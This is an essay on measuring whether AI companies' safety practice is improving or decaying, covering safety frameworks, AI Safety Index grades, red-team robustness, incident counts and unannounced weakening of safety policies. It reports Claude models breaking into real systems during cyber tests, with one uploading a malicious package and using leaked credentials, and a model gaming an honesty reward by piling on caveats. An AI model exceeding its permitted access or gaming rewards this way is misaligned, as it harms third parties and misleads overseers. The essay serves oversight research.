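# Measuring whether AI companies' safety practice is improving or decaying

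## What counts as improvement or decay in safety practice

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. People can misuse these models, for example to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the models can also act in harmful ways that nobody intended. A developer's safety practice is what it actually does to find and reduce these risks. Outsiders see little of it directly, so they use documents, test results and reports of some incidents to try to judge whether a company is becoming more or less careful.

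Much of this material comes from the companies themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will judge whether a model is dangerous and what it will then do. The research organisation METR found twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these policies set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and name conditions under which the company would halt development or release. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in 2023, and California law now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Many of those tests are red-teaming, which means attacking a system or trying to make it misbehave. Outside bodies also do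 red-teaming.

Two assessments seem to point in opposite directions. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described significant progress in the safeguards of some systems. For example, expert attackers needed about forty times as much effort to defeat the newer of two models released six months apart. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which grades nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* presented the weakened pledges as a sign that the voluntary safety system had begun to erode.

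Both findings can be true because the two groups measured different things. The Security Institute's staff attacked models and recorded how much effort it took. The pause finding concerns what companies have promised to do in a situation that may not yet have arisen. A company can make a model much harder to misuse in the same year that it withdraws a promise to stop training.

The improvement was also limited. The Security Institute broke every system it tested and found much less progress outside biological misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July, showed that the gap between companies was still wide. Of four leading models tested under identical conditions, two withstood the attacks and the other two were broken for under $300 each.

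### Four objects of measurement

A claim that AI safety is getting better or worse may be about written commitments, work done, model behaviour or harm. Written commitments are the promises in safety frameworks and similar documents. Work done, which is safety practice proper, covers the tests a company runs, the staff it assigns, the reviews it completes and the releases it delays. Model behaviour is what the systems do, under test or in use, including how well they and their filters resist attack. Harm is damage to people, property and other people's computers.

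In one episode from 2026, Anthropic's safety work failed, its models behaved badly and harm resulted, and a reader could have learned none of this from the company's safety framework. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a further case, which brought the total to four. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in a test environment built by an outside partner had left the connection open. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, where it needed several. It also said that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to do damage in pursuit of a narrow task. One model uploaded a malicious package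 to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security vendor's database.

The harm a behaviour causes depends partly on luck. In another of the four cases, a model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points along the same transcript, it carried on attacking in most of the reruns. A count of harms would include only the original, relatively mild event and miss that the model usually did worse, which a measure of behaviour would capture.

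Commitments are also a poor guide to a company's safety work because the company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and warned that the scores could err in either direction. It concluded that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is doing more or less than it publishes. The Future of Life Institute's index likewise called several companies' stated commitments an unreliable proxy for actual practice.

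Model behaviour is probably the better clue, at least for safeguards against misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between a model's capability and its robustness to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning that differences in one accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the other), and attributed the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies had put into them. So if a model has become much harder to break, that is some evidence that the company worked on its safeguards. The inference is weaker for other kinds of behaviour. In a simulated version of one of the 2026 incidents, the model from the original case took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer Claude models about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspected that changes in training had helped, but it could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning behind the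 incident. A company can see its models improve without knowing which part of its practice caused the improvement or whether it will last.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Hazardous industries have argued for decades about which measures give warning in time. Lagging indicators measure failures that have already happened, such as the number of leaks at a chemical plant. Leading indicators measure the condition of safeguards, such as the share of safety valves that passed inspection on schedule, and should change before an accident happens. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, advised companies in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) to use both so that each checks the other.

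The case for leading indicators is that serious accidents are rare, so a plant's safety can decay for years without one. After a fatal explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the Baker Panel inquiry concluded that BP's reliance on after-the-fact, or lagging, measures had impaired its ability to detect deterioration. Hopkins (2009) criticizes that passage in *Thinking about process safety*. The panel's main point was that injuries to individual workers don't measure the risk of an explosion, but Hopkins thinks the panel at times confused this with the separate question of whether an indicator is leading or lagging. Worker safety and plant safety can each have both leading and lagging indicators.

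With AI, harm is always a lagging measure, but measures of model behaviour can be leading or lagging. A red-team test before release is leading because it comes before any harm the model might do, while a count of dangerous actions in live use is lagging because it comes after the safeguards have failed to stop them. Commitments are leading indicators only if changes in their text later affect the company's work, even though a company usually writes a rule before the situation it covers arises.

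Anthropic's account of its training contains a clearer example of a leading measure. Developers train models partly by setting them tasks in artificial environments and rewarding success, and a badly built environment can reward cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for roughly a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems that ranged from rewarded cheating to broken tasks. If outsiders had been able to track the size of the unvetted backlog month by month, they would have seen a safeguard under strain before the company disclosed any incident. They could not, and this problem is common because the most useful leading indicators tend to be available only inside the company.

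### Absolute and relative improvement

Suppose a model's safeguards become twice as strong, so that an attacker who needed ten hours to defeat them now needs twenty. Over the same period the model becomes more capable, and a successful attack can do four times as much damage. If attackers spend the same total time as before, and the number of successes is inversely proportional to the hours each one takes, they succeed half as often and expected harm doubles (½ × 4 = 2). The safeguards are stronger in absolute terms but half as strong relative to the damage an attack can do.

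The fourfold figure is plausible. The Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling roughly every eight months. At that pace it quadruples in sixteen months. This gives an idea of how quickly a safeguard that was adequate at one release may become inadequate at a later one, even if nobody has weakened it, although task length is not a measure of danger and the Institute did not offer it as one.

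Companies compare their safeguards with the risks they face when they plan their work. Anthropic explained a company-wide security effort in April 2026 by saying that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". This could happen even if its security measures had not become worse, because the company had built a model that well-resourced attackers would want to steal, and its own use of autonomous AI agents had outgrown the old ways of monitoring them.

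Hours of attack and severity of harm have no natural common unit, and the ratio in the example depends on assumptions that nobody has tested. Safety frameworks suggest a more workable approach, since many already pair a level of capability with the safeguards it requires. Stelling and colleagues describe the full version, taken from established risk management: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a corresponding level. An outsider could then check, at each release, whether the safeguards met the requirement for that model. This would measure safeguards relative to risk without needing a ratio. The check would be only as good as the requirement, though, because a company that relaxed the requirement could pass every time.

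Some frameworks also compare a company's risk with that of its competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken across all companies. Each company could keep its place in the ranking even if none of their safety practices kept up with the danger.

### Tests of a trend indicator

A trend indicator is a quantity measured the same way at several dates to show whether it is rising or falling. Few of the numbers in use fully meet this definition.

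The definition of improvement has to stay fixed between measurements. SaferAI, which produced the framework scores discussed above, credited companies for all their public documents in its 2024 ratings, including system cards and research papers, but counted only safety frameworks in its later study. It had good reasons, including that companies differ greatly in how much they publish, but a company's score could change between the two rounds because of the new rules alone. The later study applies one method to every framework and its revisions, so rescoring can show a real change in the text.

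Interpreting an incident count also requires knowing the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025 and treats rising counts as a sign that deployment is outpacing companies' ability to assure safety. That may be true, but the count alone cannot establish it. Recorded incidents rose by about 55%, so the number per use rose only if use of AI grew by less than that. If use doubled, the number per use fell by about 22%.

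Even a company with all its own records can struggle to choose a denominator for its incident rate. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, then found a fourth in transcripts that search had missed. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four, with nothing else as severe. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in about 120 million. The rate fell more than two-thousandfold because the larger pool consisted mostly of activity in which such an incident was far less likely, not because safety practice improved that much. An incident rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which transcripts were searched and how thoroughly.

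Someone outside the company should make the measurement, or at least be able to check it, because even a candid company can misjudge its own case. Anthropic at first described the July incidents as closer to operational failures, but after further analysis it withdrew that reading and found misalignment in the models as well. It has since given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading companies. Outside graders without such access depend on what companies choose to release. Axios noted that the Future of Life Institute's grades rest largely on public material and company disclosures, and that four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Graders who are independent of the companies can still have a stake in the verdict.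 Axios also pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share those concerns.

There must also be enough events to distinguish a trend from chance. If a developer averages four serious incidents a year, each independent of the others, and its practice does not change, it will still have two or fewer in about 24% of years. A fall from four to two is therefore very weak evidence of improvement, whereas a fall from 400 to 200 would be hard to attribute to chance. Real incidents are also often not independent. All four of Anthropic's came from test environments built by the same partner, so for some purposes they are closer to one event than to four. Both problems are strong reasons to track near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and the results of repeated tests, which are much more plentiful than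 disasters.

The last condition is resistance to gaming. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Anthropic saw a small, clear example in February 2026 while training its Mythos Preview model. One reward was meant to encourage honesty, but the model kept earning it by piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers. Caveats are often a sign of honesty when there is no reason to fake them, but once they earned a reward, their number was no longer a good measure of the model's honesty. After seeing this and other signs of gaming, the company discarded three days of training.

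Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that publicly scoring companies' safety frameworks may lead companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. If that happens, scores will rise without any change in the companies' safety work, and they will reflect that work least accurately when they matter most to the companies.

A fixed definition is also easier to game, because developers can prepare for a test that never changes. If red-teamers use the same list of attacks every year, a company can block those attacks and little else. The Security Institute partly avoids this by measuring the same thing each time, how much expert time it takes to find an attack that works, while letting the attackers try whatever they like. But attackers learn and their tools improve, so a fall in the hours needed may reflect better attackers, weaker safeguards, or both.

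## Scorecards repeated over time

A scorecard is a set of grades that outside assessors give AI developers at one point in time. Unlike a red-team test, which covers one part of a company's work, a scorecard can cover its whistleblower protections, its lobbying and the quality of its risk assessments. Assessors could track a company's overall safety practice over time by repeating a scorecard with the same questions and standards.

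The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The first edition graded six companies and the latest graded nine. The institute kept the indicators largely stable so that the latest edition could track how each company's practices change. Whether the grades can be compared over time depends on how the institute assigns them.

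### How the AI Safety Index makes a grade

The index has 37 indicators. Each is a topic on which staff collect facts, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report safety flaws in its models. The Future of Life Institute sorts the indicators into six domains: risk assessment (six indicators), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), governance and accountability (four) and information sharing (ten). Existential safety covers how a company prepares for future systems that match or exceed human abilities and people might fail to control.

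Staff then fill in an evidence sheet for each domain. For the July 2026 edition they gathered material up to June 3, including system cards, research papers, benchmark results, company policies and news reports. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey about things that rarely become public, such as how it handles whistleblowers and whether the outside testers of its models have financial ties to it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered.

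Seven outside experts, among them the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies on these sheets, though not all of them graded every domain. The sheets set absolute standards, so in principle all the companies could earn an A, or all could earn an F. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count within a domain. One could give tests for dangerous capabilities a lot of weight and payments for reported flaws very little, and another could do the reverse. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

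An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score, so each domain counts equally, however many indicators it has. If the experts weighted indicators evenly within each domain, one of the four on existential safety would count for about 4% of the overall score, and one of the ten on information sharing for less than 2%.

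In July 2026 Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33. Anthropic's grades ran from B+ for information sharing to D+ for existential safety, where six of the nine companies failed.

The letter grades are less precise than they look because the institute appears to round scores down. OpenAI's 2.28 is much closer to a C+ (2.3) than to a C (2.0), but the scorecard shows a C, while the report's text gives it as a C+. All nine letters on the scorecard fit a rule of rounding down. The domain grades fit it too, since every company's overall score is higher than its domain letters imply. Anthropic's six letters, for example, average only 2.55.

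### Changes between the last two editions

The July scorecard lists the December results beside its own, but only as letter grades. If the institute also rounded down in December, each letter covers a range of scores, such as 2.3 to just under 2.7 for a C+. Subtracting each end of a company's December range from its July score gives the limits on how much its score could have changed.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score | Possible change in score |
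|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | −0.04 to +0.36 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | −0.42 to −0.02 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | −0.29 to +0.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | +0.02 to +0.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | −0.42 to −0.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | −0.13 to +0.17 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | −0.65 to −0.35 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | −0.83 to −0.53 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | n/a |

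A one-step grade change in one domain, such as from C to C+, moves that domain's score by 0.3 or 0.4 points. The overall score moves by a sixth of that, or 0.05 to 0.07 points. The step from F to D− is larger and moves the overall score by 0.12 points.

By this measure, OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may be trivial, since the change of letter is compatible with a drop of anywhere from 0.02 to 0.42. A drop of 0.02 would take only about three of seven experts marking the company one step lower in a single domain, while a drop of 0.42 would mean OpenAI had lost more than a full letter in each of two domains.

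Ranks are even less reliable. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, which the Future of Life Institute lists among its main findings, but it would have come fourth even if its score had not changed. In December, Meta, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek held fourth to seventh place, all with a D and within 0.3 points of one another. By July the other three had dropped below 0.9. The rise in rank is therefore not evidence that Meta improved. There is some evidence of improvement in the reviewers' comments, which noted that Meta had run more internal and external evaluations and had published a more detailed framework.

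xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and the drop in its score is too large to be explained by rounding. The grades imply a loss of at least 0.35, which is a total of 2.1 points across the six domains, or slightly more than two full letter grades. Reviewers gave xAI low marks because they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and because the company had no results on whether its models could do AI research themselves, a capability that could speed up the development of more dangerous systems.

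Some of xAI's fall may still come from changes in what the institute measured. For the first time since the index's first edition, the company did not return the survey, and answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If an expert weighted those ten evenly and cut that one from an A to an F, the domain score would fall by 0.4 and the overall score by 0.07. The indirect effect could be larger, because the survey has 16 questions about whistleblowing alone and reviewers had to grade xAI without its answers.

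The institute also added two indicators to current harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use, and carried over the other 35. Reviewers gave xAI a failing grade in that domain and cited reports that people had used its Grok model to undress people in images, including minors. A safety index should include such serious harms, but the December edition had no separate indicator for incidents, so a company with a bad record could lose marks in July partly because the experts were now assessing that record directly. The new indicators can't easily explain the whole fall, since current harms makes up only a sixth of the score and its grade would have had to drop by more than two letters to account for the fall alone.

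DeepSeek's score fell by at least 0.53, possibly more than xAI's, but its drop is harder to interpret. On governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. A grade based on missing information can change because reviewers interpret that absence differently, even if the company has changed nothing.

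The panel changed slightly when Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, joined it. If six experts grade every domain and a seventh joins who always marks a full letter lower than their average, every company's score falls by one seventh of a point, or 0.14, even if no company changes its practice. Anthropic's score fell by at most 0.04, so a general drop of 0.14 is unlikely unless Anthropic improved enough to offset it.

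The experts' standards may also rise as models become more capable. They judge a company's plans against the systems it is building, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". A plan that deserved a C for last year's models might deserve a D for this year's. Grading this way would be reasonable and would capture relative decline, but an index of this kind can't distinguish a company that has become careless from one whose practices stayed the same while its models grew more dangerous.

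New laws could have a similar effect. For the July edition, the institute showed reviewers relevant provisions of laws in California, New York and Illinois as one reference point among several. An expert who gave a company credit in December for volunteering to publish a safety framework might give less once publication looks like a legal minimum. The survey also asked for more detail about ties between companies and their outside testers, and reviewers objected that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay for some external testing. Experts could give less credit for the same tests once they know who paid for them.

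The institute could isolate several of these effects by having the panel regrade some December evidence sheets alongside the July ones, with the dates removed. If the old sheets received lower grades the second time, the difference would show how much stricter the panel had become. Without such a check, the comparison supports only a few conclusions. xAI's score fell by more than noise can explain, though the survey and the new indicators account for an unknown part of the fall. The top three kept their order, and Google DeepMind made no measurable gain. For most of the others, two editions are too few to call a change a trend.

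### Scores for the text of safety frameworks

Scoring one kind of document with fixed rules avoids much of this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks this way, using 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They gave each framework one of seven marks on each criterion, from 0% if it never mentions the subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two others then reviewed the marks.

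The weights are public, so a reader can trace a change in the total back to a particular promise. One criterion is whether a company commits its own staff to open-ended red-teaming, a search for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. It carries 70% of a subsection that makes up 20% of risk identification, which makes up 25% of the total, so it is worth 3.5% of the total. A company that went from saying nothing to making a moderately detailed commitment, scored at 50%, would gain 1.75 points. Readers can't trace a change in an AI Safety Index grade this way, because the experts' weights are private and differ from one expert to the next.

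The scores were low, ranging from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Nine of the twelve companies got zero for processes to discover unknown risks. None used a probability multiplied by a severity to state how much risk it would accept, a form that Stelling and colleagues take from established risk management. Most had no executive specifically responsible for risk.

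Companies with less capable models sometimes scored higher than leading developers. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance, while the Emirati company G42 scored 38%, partly because it promised annual external audits. Stelling and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Leading developers may have something to learn from smaller companies, or companies with less dangerous models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. If the second explanation is right, scores for promises could rise fastest among the companies whose models pose the least danger.

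The study also estimates what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 54%, so the median company could triple its score by copying commitments its competitors have already made.

One version of the paper gives the peer ceiling for risk analysis as 28%, and another gives 39%. The lower number is almost certainly a calculation error. It equals OpenAI's score, the highest of any single company in that dimension, whereas a ceiling should combine the best marks from all the companies. Risk analysis has two parts: setting a risk tolerance, which carries 35% of the marks and has a ceiling of 23%, and putting that tolerance into practice, which carries 65% and has a ceiling of 48%. The combined ceiling is 0.35 × 23 + 0.65 × 48, or about 39%. The overall ceiling of 54% confirms this, since it matches the average of the ceilings for the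 four dimensions (47%, 39%, 54% and 75%). With 28% in place of 39%, the average would be 51%. Anyone who mistook the two versions for measurements at two dates would wrongly infer that company practice had improved by eleven points.

The best evidence of change in this study comes from xAI and Google DeepMind. Both companies revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could link changes in wording to changes in scores.

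In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it might give vetted outside teams unredacted copies of its publications. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency to a statement that it "may" do so. The company lost marks for outside verification, escalation procedures and information sharing.

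Google DeepMind's version 2.0 gave twice the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research, while version 3.0 referred to "historical rates" with no multiple. In version 2.0, the company promised to update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, in response to red-teaming and new threat models. In version 3.0, it said it might update them if monitoring after release made this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind lost marks for each of these changes.

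These comparisons measure change more convincingly than anything in the AI Safety Index, because anyone can put the two texts side by side and check whether the wording became weaker. But they cover only one revision at each of two companies, and they measure commitments, not work done. A company might also weaken a promise because it has learned that the promise was badly designed. Neither company explained its changes clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether that happened, whereas Anthropic published its reasoning at length when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

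With a fixed set of criteria, assessors can also see when a framework improves in some respects and worsens in others. The Future of Life Institute lists as progress the fact that Google DeepMind's updated framework covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. A framework can cover more risks while becoming vaguer about each of them, and the change in its total score then depends on how the assessors weight coverage against precision. The marks on individual criteria are therefore more informative about a trend than the total.

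The two scorecards also show that an absolute grade means little outside its own scale. The index bases its safety frameworks domain on indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the organisation behind the 65-criterion study, but its own panel assigns the grades. That panel gave Anthropic a B−, while Stelling and colleagues had given an earlier version of Anthropic's framework about a third of the available marks. Anthropic did not improve that much between the two assessments. The panel and the researchers had different standards for a good framework, so only repeated scores from the same scorecard can show whether a company is improving or getting worse.

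### Keeping a series going

A scorecard has to be kept going for several years before it can show a trend, and most scorecards come from small organisations. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assessed what leading companies were doing to prevent catastrophic risks from AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the site and its companion site on companies' safety claims were both last updated in September 2025. The institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research as evidence, and has added newer papers and papers from companies the site never covered. This keeps the evidence current, but different people collected the earlier and later papers, perhaps with different ideas of what counts as safety research.

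SaferAI published its first round of ratings in October 2024 and an update in July 2026. It changed its rules after the first round, which shows that a series can keep its name while what it measures changes. Stanford researchers published editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which assesses how much developers disclose about their models, in October 2023 and May 2024. A change in its scores would be evidence about openness, which can rise or fall without any change in a company's safety practice.

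The set of companies changes too, and an average is comparable over time only if it covers the same companies at both dates. The nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index average 1.27. Without Mistral, which the December edition did not grade, the average is 1.39. Including Mistral therefore lowers the average by 0.12, about as much as if every company fell two steps in one domain. Companies may also leave. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies, and the institute decided to keep it for only one more edition.

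### The case for scorecards

The best argument for scorecards is that many parts of safety practice don't appear in any test of a model. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, for example, found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but had also enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. They also objected that OpenAI's leaders could override the internal group that advises on safety.

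Scoring many companies together also reveals omissions they share. None of the nine had run a human uplift trial on the model the index assessed. In such a trial, some people get access to a model and others don't, and researchers compare how well the two groups perform a step towards causing serious harm. Almost none of the companies had obtained a truly independent review of their safety evaluations. Someone reading only one company's system card might mistake either gap for that company's own oversight, when it is close to normal for the industry.

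Scorecards can also put pressure on companies to improve. The Future of Life Institute's December edition was covered by outlets including the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and *Nature*, and the institute gives each company a list of changes that could raise its grade with "relatively modest effort". Stelling and colleagues hope that comparisons will lead weaker companies to adopt stronger companies' commitments. It is hard to tell how much companies improve because of scorecards. Five companies have published and updated fuller frameworks, but they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. A company that improves after a bad grade may have been responding to the grade, the law or its own engineers. The changes that take the least effort may also raise a company's grade without doing much for safety.

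### Disclosure and safety culture

The main objection is that scorecards reward disclosure. In the AI Safety Index, a company can earn credit for publishing the standing instructions it gives its models, answering the Future of Life Institute's survey and signing voluntary codes. Some of these have value in themselves, because outsiders can't check work they don't know about. But two companies that do the same safety work will get different grades if only one describes it. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

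This matters more for trends than for rankings. A company's score may fall because its lawyers decide to publish less, or rise because a new law forces it to publish more, while its engineers go on working as before. Legal differences between countries can also affect what companies publish. Chinese companies operate under binding rules and government standards and publish fewer voluntary commitments than American companies. The institute gives its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they don't read this difference simply as neglect.

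Openness can also lower a company's grade. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to its own use of new models, and it revealed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before such use begins. Other companies may have the same problem or a worse one, but they have disclosed too little to receive the same advice. A company that expects this treatment has a reason to disclose less next time, and its grade might then rise or fall depending on how the experts judge the missing information.

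The index hardly covers some practices. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the index instead covers how they assess the models' cybersecurity risks. A company could halve that spending between two editions without affecting its grade.

Scorecards are weakest at measuring safety culture, meaning whether staff raise concerns, whether managers act on them, and what people do when a deadline conflicts with a rule. The institute concedes that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue this. Its whistleblowing indicators come closest to measuring safety culture, but they depend on complaints that reach the public. A company can have a clean record because staff have nothing to complain about or because they are afraid to complain. If it moved from the first condition to the second, its safety practice would have decayed badly, but its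 grade might not change.

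## Revision histories of safety policies

A scorecard grades a safety framework as it stands on one date, but companies revise their frameworks. To find out whether the promises have become weaker, a reader must either compare the versions line by line or rely on the company's own summary of the changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much those summaries leave out. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and checked whether the company's summary mentioned each change.

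### Counting changes to commitments

Zhu collected 43 versions of safety frameworks from the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. For nine of the 43, the company replaced an earlier file without changing the version label. Most of these replacements only corrected small errors. But when Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework in March 2025, it deleted a few words from the statement of scope, so that the framework no longer covered models that merely match the most capable existing ones.

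Seven of the twelve developers have issued more than one labelled version of their safety policies. Anthropic has issued nine, xAI five and Google DeepMind four, while OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver have issued two each.

Zhu compares each version of a policy with the next and classifies each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, with wording from "must" down to "may". A plain description in the present tense, such as "we test every model", counts as a full-strength commitment. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. A commitment that becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another counts as weakened.

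A material change is one that alters what a commitment requires. It has to affect at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger that brings it into play
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the company will disclose
- what consequence follows from a result

Rewording and renumbering don't count as material changes. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" does, because the company had promised to cover everything it named, but dropping an item that follows "for example" doesn't, because the rule it illustrated still stands.

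Zhu then reads what the company published about the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change is announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the class it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify, and it has a strict and a lenient form:

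Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The largest revision in the study is Anthropic's February 2026 update of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.2 to version 3.0. Of its 86 material changes, Anthropic announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate is 67% (58 of 86) because it counts partly announced changes as unannounced, while the lenient rate is 31% (27 of 86).

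The 31 partly announced changes account for the difference. For instance, Version 2.2 called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had grown fourfold in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind it, or had gained six months of later improvements. Anthropic announced its new schedule of reports but not that it had dropped this trigger. One of the silent changes ended a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's account of the revision was about 14,000 words, the longest in the study, but it explained the company's reasoning rather than going through the commitments one by one.

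### Weakened commitments and unannounced changes

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
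| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account | no account |

When companies materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it 75% of the time. Companies published accounts of eight revisions, and these left out 64% of the material changes on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one. This silent revision rate can't be calculated for xAI, which told readers the least, because it published no account of any of its four revisions.

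By contrast, Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026 strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Meta's revision the same month strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones. The 75% figure excludes additions. If they are included, weakenings fall to 48% of the 480 material changes in the table. Companies have mostly been weakening old commitments while adding new ones, and the count doesn't show whether the new ones are worth as much.

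Zhu also found that, on the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. This result is less secure than the first two. The gap almost disappears on the lenient reading (33% against 30%), so companies usually did mention the general area of a loosened commitment but didn't make clear that they had loosened it. Much of the gap on the strict reading also comes from one revision, Google DeepMind's move to version 3.1, in which all six weakenings were silent but only two of the ten strengthenings were. Without that revision, the gap narrows from 18 points to about nine. The significance test (p = 0.022) assumes that the changes are independent, although changes in the same revision have the same writers and are described in the same account.

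The people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what is new, so Zhu doesn't infer that companies hide weakenings on purpose. Diane Vaughan's work on organisational drift would explain why changelogs omit some changes, since no part of a large organisation sees all the changes the organisation makes, but it wouldn't explain why they omit unflattering changes more often.

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model made the first pass, and further runs and two other Claude models checked the results. This is a possible conflict of interest, because Anthropic makes Claude and about a third of the changes are to Anthropic's own framework. The checks agreed closely on which changes were material and whether they weakened a commitment, but much less on whether a company had announced a change. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to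 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64% and the share of weakenings from 77% to 75%. The direction of change is therefore the most reliable finding and the lenient rate the least reliable.

The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a company splits one promise into three and describes the change in general terms, one silent change can become three. When changes are counted by section of the document, 49% are silent on the strict reading. Nobody has measured other regulated industries this way, so we can't tell whether either figure is unusually high.

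### Weaker text and weaker practice

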